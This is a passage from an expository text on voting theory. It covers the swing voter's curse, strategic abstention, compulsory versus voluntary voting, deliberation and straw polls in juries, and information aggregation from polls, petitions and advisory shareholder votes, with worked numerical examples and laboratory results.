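But if one candidate has more partisans and every uninformed independent abstains, those partisans can decide the election. In one of the paper's examples, 36% of the electorate are partisans of A, 28% are partisans of B and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom know which candidate is better. An electorate of a million would then have 36,000 informed independents and 324,000 uninformed ones. If all the uninformed independents abstained, A would win by 360,000 votes to 316,000 even when B was better. If they all voted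 for the candidate they thought more likely to be better, that candidate would always win, even when the informed independents knew the other was better.

In equilibrium, about 80,000 of the uninformed voters vote for B and the other 244,000 abstain. The 80,000 votes cancel A's advantage in partisans, so the informed voters decide the election by a margin of about 36,000.

In a large electorate, uninformed voters offset A's extra partisans by voting for B, even if they start out 90% sure that A is better. If they didn't, the race could be close only if the informed voters had backed B. An uninformed voter who assumes her vote is pivotal would therefore infer that B was better, and this inference would outweigh her prior belief. The inference weakens as more of the uninformed vote for B, so only enough of them do so to roughly cancel the partisans' advantage, and the rest abstain. If there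 are too few uninformed voters to cancel it, they all vote for B.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that large elections fully aggregate information in this model too. Independents get the candidate they want as long as their number exceeds the difference in size between the two groups of partisans.

The model's turnout predictions also differ from those of theories based on voting costs. A bigger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter, but it doesn't change the share of people who abstain. Turnout can be higher when the race is less close. If the informed share of independents in the example doubled from 10% to 20%, abstention would fall from 24% to 21% of the electorate, while the winning margin would grow from about 5% to 9% of the votes cast.

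### Why many non-experts still vote

Real voters are rarely either infallible or completely uninformed. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) instead assumes that everyone has some evidence about which of two policies is better, and that its accuracy varies continuously from 50% to 100%. Each citizen knows how accurate her own evidence is. There are no partisans, voting is free, and a simple majority decides.

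In equilibrium, citizens vote according to their signals if their accuracy is above a cutoff, and abstain otherwise. McMurray found that the cutoff does not approach 100% as the electorate grows, even though a citizen with 99% accuracy can then expect thousands of others to know more than she does. If accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the cutoff in a large electorate is about 71%, and 59% of citizens vote, including some who are less accurate than the average citizen.

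Those who vote in this example are right 85% of the time on average, so right votes outnumber wrong ones by about 5.8 to 1. One more vote can affect the result only if the other votes are tied or one policy leads by a single vote. For every 100 ties, there are about 241 cases in which the better policy leads by one vote and 41 in which it trails by one. A vote for the better policy can affect the result in the 141 cases where the policies are tied or the better one trails. A vote for the worse policy can affect it in the 341 cases where they are tied or the better one leads. A wrong vote is therefore 2.4 times as likely to matter as a right one, so a citizen should vote only if her odds of being right are better than 2.4 to 1, which means an accuracy of at least 71%.

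The figure of 2.4 is the square root of 5.8, and in large electorates the cutoff always satisfies:

odds that a voter at the cutoff is right = √(odds that an average voter is right)

This condition doesn't depend on the number of voters. A larger electorate contains more experts, but the number of people who vote for the wrong policy grows in the same proportion, so the balance between a one-vote lead and a one-vote deficit stays the same.

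We can also understand the cutoff using Bayes's rule. An average vote multiplies the odds in favour of a policy by 5.8, and the signal of a citizen at the cutoff multiplies them by 2.4, so two signals like hers are worth one average vote. She can't cast half a vote, so the group does better if people vote when their evidence is worth more than half an average vote and abstain when it is worth less.

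The cutoff stays below 100% even if some citizens are infallible. If a fifth of the electorate always knew the better policy and the others' accuracy was spread evenly as before, McMurray's condition implies that about 42% of the others would still vote. (McMurray puts this at half, but his calculation overstates the share of fallible people among those who vote.) In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model without partisans, everyone is either infallible or ignorant, so in a large electorate only the infallible vote. If everyone is equally accurate, as in Condorcet's theorem, everyone votes.

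McMurray tried other distributions of accuracy and got similar turnout: 52% if expertise is rare, and 56% if even the best-informed citizen is right only 51% of the time. He points out that turnout in real elections is often in this range. This is only weak support for the model, because turnout also depends on many things the model leaves out. The winning margins vary far more, from 70% of the vote in the first example to 1% in the last. The last example looks most like an ordinary public election.

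Better information can raise or lower turnout. A citizen who learns more becomes more willing to vote, but others then have more reason to leave the decision to her. If people who already vote become better informed, turnout falls, but the group's decisions improve.

### Compulsory and voluntary voting

McMurray proved that making everyone vote worsens the decision in his model, even though everyone holds useful evidence. Discouraging people above the cutoff from voting also worsens it. McLennan showed that the best possible plan for a group with a shared aim is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium of McMurray's model some people abstain.

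A committee of 21 shows both effects. Suppose each member's accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Who votes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.6% |
| Members who are at least 71% accurate | 0.3% |
| Members who are at least 90% accurate | 1.6% |

An ideal rule would give more weight to more accurate members. A simple count can't do that, but allowing abstention partly compensates, because members who choose to vote reveal that they are fairly confident. Compulsory voting removes this information.

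Voluntary voting can be better than compulsory voting even if everyone is equally well informed. Krishna and Morgan (2009), in *Voluntary Voting*, studied signals that are more reliable in one state than in the other. In a version of their three-voter example, three inspectors decide by majority whether a flood wall is sound. The wall is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Nobody finds a crack in a sound wall, but each inspector has a 70% chance of finding one in a faulty wall. If all three vote honestly, they are wrong 10.8% of the time, mostly because two inspectors who found nothing outvote one who found a crack.

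Honest voting is not an equilibrium if everyone must vote. An inspector who found nothing can change the outcome only if one of the others found a crack, which would prove that the wall is faulty. In the best equilibrium in which all three follow the same plan, inspectors who found nothing vote "faulty" about 6% of the time, and the error rate is 10.2%. If abstaining is allowed, they abstain about 36% of the time and otherwise vote "sound", and the error rate falls to 8.5%. Changing the rule so that one vote of "faulty" condemns the wall would help much more, since three honest inspectors would then be wrong only 1.4% of the time.

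Krishna and Morgan proved that people who can abstain never vote against their signals in this type of model, and that voluntary voting is more accurate than compulsory voting when voting takes no time or effort. When it does, large electorates still choose the right candidate under either system, but voluntary voting wastes less of people's time.

These results apply more directly to committees than to countries. More than 40 countries had compulsory voting laws when Krishna and Morgan wrote, but such laws can usually only make people turn up. Because the ballot is secret, voters can still leave it blank. On some committees, members who attend can't avoid affecting the result. A university promotion committee, for instance, may need a majority of those present to approve a promotion, so an abstention counts as a "no".

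Supporters of compulsory voting also argue that high turnout makes a government more legitimate and gives poorer people more of a voice. Krishna and Morgan's model, in which all voters want the same thing, covers neither claim. Models in which voters' interests conflict differ on whether voluntary turnout is too high or too low, and in some of them fines for not voting make people better off overall.

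*Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* argues against compulsion on the simpler ground that people with little interest in politics will vote more or less at random if they have to, which gives the less popular candidate a better chance. The effect is small in a big election unless the race is close. A million people who voted by tossing a coin would typically shift the margin by only about a thousand votes. Uninformed voters who all leaned the same way could shift it far more.

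### A laboratory test

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) tested two predictions about less-informed voters with 56 Princeton students. The first is that they abstain to let experts decide, which seems natural. The second, which seems less natural, is that they vote for the candidate they think is probably worse in order to offset partisans.

In each round, a group of seven students had to identify which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Both jars held six white balls, but the first also held two red ones and the second two yellow ones. Each student privately looked at one ball. A coloured ball revealed the jar and a white one revealed nothing, so each student had a 25% chance of being informed. The students then voted for a jar or abstained, and in some rounds a computer added two or four votes for the first jar to represent partisans.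 Every student earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they voted.

The informed students voted for the correct jar all 422 times. The table shows what the uninformed ones did, with the equilibrium predictions in brackets.

| Chance of first jar | Computer votes for first jar | Abstained | Voted for second jar | Voted for first jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
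| 1/2 | 0 | 91% (100%) | 8% (0%) | 0.5% (0%) |
| 1/2 | 2 | 51% (64%) | 43% (36%) | 6% (0%) |
| 1/2 | 4 | 19% (24%) | 77% (76%) | 4% (0%) |
| 5/9 | 0 | 73% (100%) | 7% (0%) | 20% (0%) |
| 5/9 | 2 | 63% (67%) | 30% (33%) | 6% (0%) |
| 5/9 | 4 | 38% (27%) | 58% (73%) | 4% (0%) |

Battaglini and colleagues compared these results with Matsusaka's theory that people vote when they feel confident of their choice, whether or not their votes are likely to matter. If the theory were right, uninformed students would always abstain when the jars were equally likely. When the first jar was more likely, they would sometimes vote for it but never for the second. Instead, they voted for the second jar more often as the computer added votes for the first, even when the first was more likely.

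The confidence theory matched the results better when the first jar was more likely and the computer cast no votes. In that case, uninformed students voted for the first jar a fifth of the time, though most of these votes came from one of the two sessions, and they became less common with practice. Such votes led some groups to wrong decisions. When exactly one student in a group was informed and the computer cast no votes, the group should always have been right. It was right 87.5% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75% of the time when the first was more likely.

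These students came much closer to the theory than most of those in Esponda and Vespa's experiments, possibly because they didn't need to think about being pivotal. A student could leave the choice to those who had seen a coloured ball, and cancel the computer's votes because they were obviously uninformed. In a real election, it is much harder to tell how many partisans each side has and which voters are well informed.

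### Incomplete ballots

Voters often choose a candidate in one race and leave another race on the same ballot blank, which political scientists call *roll-off*. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain this, because these voters are already there. Feddersen and Pesendorfer report that about 3.1 million people in Illinois voted for governor in 1994, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Tiredness doesn't explain the gap either, since constitutional proposals come first on the Illinois ballot.

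Voters in California followed a similar pattern that year. According to figures that Battaglini and colleagues cite from Wattenberg, McAllister and Salvanto, over 35% of those who voted for governor skipped the votes on whether to keep state supreme court judges, but only 2% skipped two ballot propositions seven places further down. Wattenberg and colleagues also found that people who complete their ballots are better informed on average than those who don't.

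Voters also leave blanks under proportional representation. In 2011, Peruvians voted on a single ballot for a president, a national congress and the Andean Parliament, with both legislatures elected proportionally. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014) report in *The Marginal Voter's Curse* that 88% of those who turned out cast a valid vote for president, 77% for congress and 61% for the Andean Parliament. The remainder in each case includes spoilt ballots as well as deliberate blanks.

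Herrera and colleagues showed that uninformed voters have a reason to abstain even in proportional elections. The swing voter's curse might seem not to apply there, because every vote shifts the result slightly and nobody has to imagine a tie. But mistaken votes move the result further than correct ones. If the better party has three of five votes, or 60%, a vote for the other party cuts that share to 50%, and another vote for the better party then brings it back only to 57%. In their model, this makes turnout in large elections lower under proportional representation than under majority rule. In their laboratory test, poorly informed voters abstained more than well-informed ones under both systems, though not at the rates the model predicted.

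Roll-off is therefore good evidence against the view that people abstain only because voting takes effort, but it doesn't show that they abstain strategically. People may leave a race blank because they don't care about it, or because, as Matsusaka supposed, they don't like to vote when they feel unsure. Like strategic abstention, both explanations predict that better-informed people vote more.

In a Copenhagen referendum on reorganising local government, Lassen found that turnout was higher in the randomly chosen districts that had already tried out the proposed system. He concluded that the extra information had made people more likely to vote, but couldn't tell whether this was because they felt surer of their choice or because they had less reason to defer to others.

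A sharper test would be to check whether people abstain more when *others* become better informed, which only the strategic theory predicts. McMurray suggests that this could help explain why American turnout fell over decades in which education levels rose, but many other things changed too. Researchers could look for the same effect in roll-off by informing some voters about an obscure race and checking whether neighbours who knew those voters had been informed, but had learned nothing new themselves, left that race blank more often.

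## Deliberation and straw polls before a vote

Voters who abstain or vote against their own signals are acting on guesses about what the others know, and if they could talk before voting, they could ask instead. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Timothy Feddersen says of his own jury model that the voting rule wouldn't matter if jurors discussed the case first, because they would have no private information left. This holds only if jurors are honest with each other, and a juror who wants a particular verdict may not be.

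### Jurors who need the same evidence

Coughlan studied a simple form of discussion, the *straw poll*. Each juror privately declares "guilty" or "innocent" in a nonbinding vote, everyone sees the totals, and then the jury takes its real vote.

Suppose twelve jurors have signals that are correct 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and conviction requires a unanimous vote. Every juror has a threshold of doubt of one half, so they all want to convict if at least seven of the twelve signals point to guilt. If they all report their signals honestly in the straw poll, everyone learns the count and votes the same way.

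No juror can gain by lying in the straw poll. A false report changes the count by one, which usually doesn't affect the verdict. When it does, the jury reaches the opposite of the verdict she would choose if she saw all twelve signals. She also has no reason to vote against the others in the final vote, since she agrees with the verdict. With the straw poll, this jury convicts 4% of innocent defendants and acquits 12% of guilty ones, compared with 21% and 48% without it.

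The jurors don't need identical thresholds for this to work. They only need to agree on how many guilty signals justify a conviction. With three jurors and the same 70% signals, the probability of guilt depends on the count as follows:

| Guilty signals out of three | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 93% |

Coughlan found that when jurors know one another's thresholds, everyone can be honest in the straw poll only if they would all convict on the same evidence. Jurors with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 both need two guilty signals to convict, so they never disagree once they know the count. A juror with a threshold of 0.75 needs three, and so can disagree with the juror at 0.65 even though their thresholds are closer together.

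More accurate signals make this condition easier to meet. On a jury of twelve with signals that are 60% accurate, a juror with a threshold of 0.8 needs eight guilty signals and one with a threshold of 0.9 needs nine. With signals that are 80% accurate, each needs only seven.

### A juror who convicts more readily

The condition fails if one juror is known to convict more readily than the rest. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005) gives a three-juror example, and a similar one works with the table above. Two cautious jurors have thresholds of 0.8, so they will convict only if all three signals point to guilt. The third has a threshold of 0.5 and needs only two guilty signals. Conviction must be unanimous.

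Suppose that the third juror has an innocent signal and expects the others to report honestly and believe what she tells them. Her report can change the verdict only if both of them have guilty signals. Guilt is then 70% likely, which is enough for her to convict but not for them. If she tells the truth, they will acquit. If she says "guilty", they will think that guilt is 93% likely and convict, so she lies. Majority rule gives her the same reason to lie, because the two cautious jurors decide the verdict under either rule.

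The cautious jurors know that the third juror would say "guilty" whatever she had seen, so they ignore her report and rely on their own two signals. If both signals point to guilt, the probability of guilt is 84%, and they convict. The jury now convicts 9% of innocent defendants instead of 3%, and 49% of guilty ones instead of 34%. The third juror prefers these results to those of an honest discussion, while the other two are worse off.

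If the cautious jurors had thresholds of 0.9, however, she would be worse off too. Two guilty signals would not convince them, and they couldn't believe her report of a third, so the jury would always acquit. All three jurors would do better if she could prove what she had seen.

### When jurors don't know one another's thresholds

In that example, the third juror knows exactly whom she is trying to persuade. Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that jurors who are unsure of one another's thresholds may be more honest, because they can't tell which way a lie will push the verdict.

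Suppose that each of the three jurors knows only her own threshold, and thinks that each of the others is equally likely to have a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. They decide by majority after a straw poll. A juror with a threshold of 0.5 and an innocent signal is considering whether to lie and say "guilty" in the poll. There is about a 5% chance that both colleagues have thresholds of 0.8 and guilty signals, in which case the lie will produce a conviction that she wants. There is about a 10% chance that both colleagues have thresholds of 0.5 and only one has a guilty signal, in which case the lie will lead them to outvote her and convict when guilt is just 30% likely. The bad conviction would hurt her as much as the good one would help her, and it is twice as likely, so she tells the truth.

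A cautious juror with a guilty signal faces a similar choice. If she says "innocent", she might stop two less cautious colleagues from convicting when guilt is only 70% likely. But she might also stop two cautious colleagues from convicting when guilt is 93% likely, which she would regret. The two effects nearly cancel, but she does slightly better by reporting her signal honestly.

This honesty is fragile, because everyone in this example tells the truth only if the chance that a given colleague is cautious is between about 49% and 59%. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's own example, in which the less cautious jurors would convict on a single guilty signal, is more favourable to honesty. But it relies on the special assumption that each juror minds every verdict she disagrees with equally, however strong the evidence. If jurors minded a verdict more when it was more likely to be wrong, as in the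 other jury models, at least one type of juror in their example would always lie.

### Why unanimity can discourage candour

Now suppose the same three jurors, still unsure of one another's thresholds, must be unanimous to convict. The juror with a threshold of 0.5 and an innocent signal can now lie in the straw poll without risking a conviction she opposes. If the poll shows that she has misled her colleagues into convicting on weak evidence, she can block the conviction by voting to acquit. Her lie therefore affects the verdict only when she wants to convict, so she always says "guilty".

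Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved this in a much more general setting. Under unanimity, full honesty is an equilibrium only if the jurors are certain they would all agree after seeing all the evidence. The proof assumes that evidence could change any juror's mind, that some evidence would convince everyone to convict, and that all jurors agree which signals are worse for the defendant. They also showed that if full honesty is possible under unanimity, it is possible under every other rule that requires a fixed number of votes. The reverse isn't true, because majority rule can sometimes support full honesty among jurors who might disagree.

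People often defend unanimity because it makes jurors listen to everyone. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since jurors may speak more and still be less truthful. The theorem also covers only complete honesty, and partial communication can still help. According to *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006), Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani found that two people with private and possibly conflicting preferences share some of their information, and that talking leads to better decisions than silence.

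Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that if committee members must declare their biases before a debate, they know who disagrees with whom, and complete honesty becomes impossible under any rule. But listeners who know a speaker's bias can also discount what she says, as the cautious jurors did. A committee that hides its members' interests loses this protection in return for a chance of honesty, which exists only within a narrow range in the example above.

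The case against unanimity also depends on jurors being unable to prove what they know. Under unanimity, jurors can gain only by making the defendant look guiltier, because anyone who thinks the case is too weak can block a conviction. If a juror with a guilty signal could prove it, the others could safely treat silence as a sign of innocence, and a juror with an innocent signal could not mislead them. Under majority rule, a cautious juror might have reason to hide a guilty signal, so silence would be harder to interpret.

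Whether jurors share information honestly also depends on the type of evidence. In the two-signal model, a juror always knows which lie would make conviction more likely. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) considered evidence whose meaning depends partly on how well it fits with what others have seen, so a juror who hasn't heard the others can't be sure which false report would help her. Deimen and colleagues found that in many such cases, all the jurors can share their information honestly even though they might disagree about the verdict afterwards.

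### Why the voting rule may stop mattering

Besides taking a straw poll, jurors can speak in turn, change their minds, talk in pairs or go round the table several times. Gerardi and Yariv allowed any such procedure and found that all voting rules except unanimity then have the same set of equilibrium outcomes. An outcome here is the probability of conviction for each combination of the jurors' private information and preferences.

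An example with four jurors illustrates how voting rules differ without discussion. Each juror's signal is correct 75% of the time, and two jurors have a conviction threshold of 0.4 while the other two have a threshold of 0.6. If two votes are enough to convict, then in one equilibrium three jurors follow their signals and the fourth, who has a threshold of 0.6, always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts whenever at least two of the first three have guilty signals.

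If conviction requires three votes, the jury could produce the same verdicts only if the fourth juror always voted guilty. But her vote would matter only when exactly two of the others had guilty signals. If her own signal was innocent, the defendant would be guilty with 50% probability, so she would vote to acquit.

With discussion, the jury can reach those verdicts under either rule. The first three jurors report their signals, and all four then vote for whichever verdict at least two of the reports support. Since everyone votes the same way, no single vote can change the result, whether conviction takes two votes or three. The fourth juror therefore has no reason to vote differently, even when she dislikes the verdict. The jurors' incentives to report honestly are also the same under both rules, because the reports determine the verdict in the same way.

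Gerardi and Yariv's argument extends beyond juries to choices among several options and to any voting system in which no one person can overturn what everyone else has agreed on. The result still holds when jurors avoid any vote that could never help them and might hurt them, as long as there are no extreme partisans.

If conviction requires unanimity, a single juror can block a conviction the jury had agreed on, so some equilibria that exist under other rules disappear. Losing them is sometimes good, for example when unanimity rules out the majority-rule equilibrium in which jurors ignore all the evidence and convict every defendant.

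As this example shows, the shared set of outcomes can contain both terrible and excellent verdicts. The theorem doesn't establish which of them a jury will reach, or that two juries using different rules will reach the same one. A jury that needs only a simple majority might stop talking as soon as it has one, while a jury that needs ten votes out of twelve keeps going and learns more. Gerardi and Yariv report that 30 US states used non-unanimous rules in civil cases, requiring between two thirds and seven eighths of the jury to agree. Their theorem implies that explaining or defending these differences requires considering how each rule affects the discussion.

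### Deliberation in the laboratory

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested how much the voting rule matters when people can talk. They varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests, whether they could communicate before voting, and whether a decision required a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity.

Without deliberation, the three voting rules produced significantly different results, in the direction predicted by theories of strategic voting. When people could talk, these differences shrank significantly and decisions improved under every rule. People generally sent their messages to the whole group and revealed their private information, and their messages were good predictors of the group's choice.

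Gerardi and Yariv's theorem shows only that groups using different rules could reach the same decisions. In the experiment, they tended to do so, and the decisions were good. The results are also more encouraging than Coughlan's model would suggest for groups with conflicting interests. But participants didn't know one another's preferences, so the experiment didn't directly test his condition.

In an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, which used a straw poll like Coughlan's, people revealed much of their information, but less than his theory predicts for groups with identical interests. The experiments together suggest that people are more honest than theory predicts when their interests conflict and less honest than it predicts when their interests agree. This may be because many people don't work out when lying would benefit them. Le Quement and Marcin (2020), in *Communication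 and voting in heterogeneous committees*, examined whether concern for others or limits on reasoning could explain how people communicate in committees with differing preferences. Their results fit a model in which people differ in how strategically they think.

If this is the main reason for honesty, honesty may not last in a permanent committee. Jurors decide only one case together, but committee members can learn over the years which claims win votes.

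### Committees that answer to someone else

Even when talking helps a committee get what it wants, it may not help the person who appointed it. Suppose a mayor asks three engineers to decide whether the town needs a flood wall. The wall is as likely to be needed as not, and each engineer has a signal that is correct 70% of the time. The engineers all have thresholds of 0.5, so they would build if two of the three signals were favourable. The mayor has a threshold of 0.8, so she would build only if all three were.

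If the engineers can talk, they will pool their signals and build whenever two are favourable, even if the mayor requires a unanimous vote. She might therefore consider banning straw polls. Ali and Bohren (2018), in *Should Straw Polls be Banned?*, studied such bans for committees whose members agree with each other but not with the person who appointed them. They concluded that she generally can't gain from a ban if the committee decides by an ordinary vote threshold, although she may if the committee happens to play an equilibrium that suits her.

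In the mayor's case, if the engineers can't talk and need a unanimous vote, they sometimes vote yes despite unfavourable signals to compensate for the strict rule, as the jurors do in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

| How the engineers decide | Unneeded walls built | Needed walls not built |
|---|---|---|
| They pool their signals | 22% | 22% |
| They can't talk, and all follow the same plan | 14% | 50% |
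| They can't talk, and one always votes yes | 9% | 51% |

The mayor's threshold of 0.8 means she considers building an unneeded wall four times as bad as failing to build a needed one. If the engineers all follow the same plan, she does slightly better by banning discussion than by allowing it, but she would do better still by dismissing the committee and building nothing. If her threshold were 0.75, she would do best to let them talk. Banning discussion is not better than both allowing it and dismissing the committee at any threshold.

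The ban does help her if one engineer always votes yes and the other two follow their signals, which is also an equilibrium. But she can't make the engineers coordinate this way just by forbidding them to talk.

### Experts with unequal audiences

Talk can make decisions worse even when everybody wants the same thing and tells the truth. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, studied groups in which some members are experts with independent signals and the others have no information. Before a majority vote, each expert can privately recommend an option to her own audience. Such advice is common. The paper cites an estimate that about 30% of Americans often or sometimes tell people how to vote.

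Suppose a committee has five experts, each correct 70% of the time, and four uninformed members who all listen to the same expert. If the uninformed members abstain, the five experts decide by majority and are right 84% of the time. If the four follow that expert's advice, she controls five of the nine votes, so the other experts' opinions make no difference and the committee is right only 70% of the time.

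A strategic follower would notice that her vote can matter only if all four of the other experts disagree with the one she listens to, and that this expert is then wrong with probability 93%. So it is not an equilibrium for all four followers to take this advice.

Milder imbalances can be harder to escape. Suppose the committee has the same five experts but only two uninformed members, who listen to different experts. Following their advice is an equilibrium, because a follower's vote matters when the other members are tied, and in most such ties her expert is on the side with more signals. But when those two experts agree and the other three disagree with them, the two experts' side wins by four votes to three. The committee is right 82% of the time, compared with 84% if the uninformed members abstained.

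Buechel and Mechtenberg found that honest advice does no harm if all the experts have equal voting power, meaning that each expert and her followers could change the result equally often. There is also always an equilibrium in which the uninformed members ignore the advice and let the experts decide, so communication is harmful only when people use it badly.

In two laboratory experiments, uninformed voters were more likely to abstain when their expert had an excessively large audience, but not likely enough to prevent worse decisions. Decisions were worse in more unbalanced networks. Experts usually shared their information when they felt well informed, but those with too much influence and less confidence in their signals were more reluctant.

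### Public polls and uninformed voters

If all five experts spoke to the whole committee, the uninformed members would know which option most experts supported and could safely vote for it. A public poll can similarly inform voters in an election. In the truthful equilibrium in *Informational roles of pre-election polls*, everyone votes, including uninformed independents who would otherwise abstain.

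An example from Feddersen and Pesendorfer suggests how this could work. Their electorate of a million has 360,000 partisans of candidate A, 280,000 partisans of B, 36,000 informed independents and 324,000 uninformed independents. Suppose everyone answers a poll truthfully and the uninformed independents say they are undecided. A leads either way, by 396,000 to 280,000 if A is the better candidate and by 360,000 to 316,000 if B is.

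If uninformed voters know roughly how many partisans each side has, they can infer from A's narrower lead that B is better. If they all vote for B, B wins by 640,000 votes to 360,000 after trailing in the poll. A's partisans can't prevent this by lying, because claiming to support B would make A's lead in the poll even smaller.

This inference would be much less reliable if voters were unsure how many partisans each side had, since a narrow lead could then mean that A had fewer partisans. Truthful answers also depend on voting requiring no effort or expense, since the underdog effect could otherwise give A's partisans a reason to lie.

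## When many biased advisers reveal the truth

The mayor in the polling examples chose how much to spend, so every answer moved her decision slightly. Many advisers face a receiver with a yes-or-no choice. Shareholders vote on proposals that managers are free to reject, citizens sign petitions, and engineers recommend for or against a flood wall. The receiver counts the reports but isn't bound by them. One report can change her decision only if the others leave her close to the level of evidence she requires to say yes, so each sender has to consider which decision they would want in that case.

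### Better signals or more senders

Suppose a mayor must decide whether to build a wall of fixed height, which is equally likely to be needed or not. An odd number of residents each have a signal that is correct 70% of the time, and each reports "yes" or "no". The mayor wants to build if the probability that the wall is needed is above a threshold of 0.5. The residents all have a threshold of 0.2.

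If everyone reports honestly, the mayor follows the majority, so a resident's report matters only if the others split evenly. In that case the others' signals cancel, and a resident with a negative signal puts the chance that the wall is needed at 30%. That is high enough for the resident to want the wall, but not for the mayor, so the resident says "yes". This holds however many residents there are, because an even split carries no information.

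If the signals are 80% accurate, the same resident puts the chance at 20%, exactly her threshold, so she has no reason to lie. Honest reporting is just barely an equilibrium, again for any odd number of residents. Honesty here depends on the accuracy of the signals and not on the number of people, unlike in polls about how much to spend, where honesty broke down as the poll grew.

But the mayor can learn a great deal even if residents sometimes lie. Suppose signals are 70% accurate and residents with negative signals occasionally say "yes". Each "yes" is then slightly weaker evidence that the wall is needed, so an even split among the others now suggests that it is not. In equilibrium, residents lie just often enough to lower a pivotal resident's estimate from 30% to 20%, where she is willing to give either answer. The table shows the most informative equilibrium in which all residents follow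 the same plan.

| Residents | Negative signals reported as "yes" | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if everyone were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reports carry no information | 50% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 77% | 84% |
| 11 | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| 101 | 0.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Lying becomes rarer as the group grows because the effects of slightly weakening each "yes" add up. With fifty "yes" answers, each needs to be only slightly weaker evidence for the estimate to fall by the required amount.

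This works with 70% signals but not with much weaker ones because the report that tips the mayor's decision must multiply the odds that the wall is needed by at least 4 when it changes from "no" to "yes". Before the change, the odds must be no higher than 0.25, or a resident with a negative signal would rather say "yes". After it, they must be at least 1, or the mayor wouldn't build. With 70% signals, the change replaces at most one negative signal with a positive one, which multiplies the odds by up to 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44. Much weaker signals can't multiply them by 4. When everyone is honest, the change raises the odds from 0.43 to 2.33, which is a big enough increase but starts too high. A few lies lower the starting point to 0.25.

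With 60% signals, one report can multiply the odds by only 2.25, and no amount of lying makes the jump big enough. The mayor then learns nothing, whether she hears from five residents or five million. In general, a large group can inform the receiver if:

receiver's threshold odds ÷ senders' threshold odds < (p ÷ (1 − p))²

In this example, p must be above two thirds. If the receiver is more eager to act than the senders, the same condition applies with the two threshold odds swapped.

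### Shareholder votes and petitions

Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, traces this all-or-nothing pattern to two earlier studies. In one, *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, Levit and Malenko (2010) found that advisory votes fail to convey shareholders' views to managers unless the two groups' interests are closely aligned, whereas binding votes always convey some information. In some cases, however, an advisory vote conveys more than a binding one, so shareholders would not necessarily choose to make their votes binding.

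The other study, *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017), applies a similar model to petitions and protests. If citizens' signals are too imprecise, the policymaker can't learn from them however many citizens there are, even if her aims differ only slightly from theirs. Suppose the residents' threshold is 0.45 instead of 0.2, so they nearly agree with the mayor, but their signals are only 52% accurate. A million of them would together hold almost conclusive evidence about the wall, yet she could learn nothing from a petition. A referendum would avoid this problem because its result would bind her.

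Battaglini also showed that social media can sometimes make aggregation possible where it would otherwise fail. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) explain how in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, using a version of the model in which members of a group share their signals before deciding whether to protest. Suppose that signals are 60% accurate, that citizens protest if they put the chance that the new policy is better above 20%, and that the other groups' turnout leaves the odds even. A citizen acting alone on a negative signal would put the chance at 40% and protest anyway. A group of five whose signals were all negative would put it at 12% and stay at home. Because groups stay at home when the evidence against the policy is strong, a large turnout is better evidence in its favor. But each group acts as one person, so the policymaker sees fewer independent reports.

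They tested the model in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants' protests revealed more about their signals than the theory predicted. But when citizens' aims were further from the policymaker's, their protests were less informative and policymakers heeded them less. Sharing signals within groups made protests significantly more informative in both settings, but clearly improved policymakers' decisions only on Mechanical Turk. Overconfidence may explain the unexpected honesty, since a citizen who overrates her own signal is less willing to act against it.

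These models also assume that protesting is no burden. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, added a burden that varies from person to person, and activists who turn up whatever the evidence. They found that this burden can make a protest more informative when the policymaker's aims are far from the citizens'. A resident who saw no flooding may still want the wall, but one who saw water at her door has more to gain from it and will go to more trouble to march for it. Some residents will therefore march only if their signals are positive, so the policymaker can learn something about the signals from turnout.

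If the number of activists is too unpredictable, the policymaker can't learn anything from a protest's turnout, and citizens have little reason to act on their signals. Ekmekci and Lauermann found that a small change in costs can make an informative protest collapse.

### When knowing the facts would not settle the matter

The mayor and the residents would agree if they knew whether the wall was needed. They differ only in how much doubt they will accept. Chen adds *disagreement states*, in which the senders and the receiver would want different decisions even if they all knew the truth.

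One of Chen's examples is an advisory vote on whether one company should buy another. Everyone agrees on whether to make a very profitable or a disastrous deal. Shareholders would reject middling deals, but these appeal to a manager who wants to run a bigger company.

Suppose each shareholder gets a favourable signal 70% of the time if the deal is good, 50% if it is middling and 30% if it is bad. If all 1,000 shareholders voted honestly, the manager would go ahead when more than about 40% voted yes, because that share separates middling deals from bad ones. A shareholder's vote would then matter only when about 400 of the others voted yes. A good deal would produce about 700 yes votes, so a shareholder whose vote mattered would infer that the deal was middling or bad. She would vote no even with a favourable signal, and so would everyone else.

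A little lying can't solve this problem as it did for the flood wall. If shareholders' votes depended on their signals to any fixed degree, however slight, the tally in a large enough company would clearly separate all three kinds of deal, and a pivotal shareholder could again rule out a good one. Chen proved that as the number of senders grows, each message must convey almost nothing in every equilibrium where the senders all follow the same plan. The receiver can still learn something from all the messages together, but never enough to identify the state, however many senders there are.

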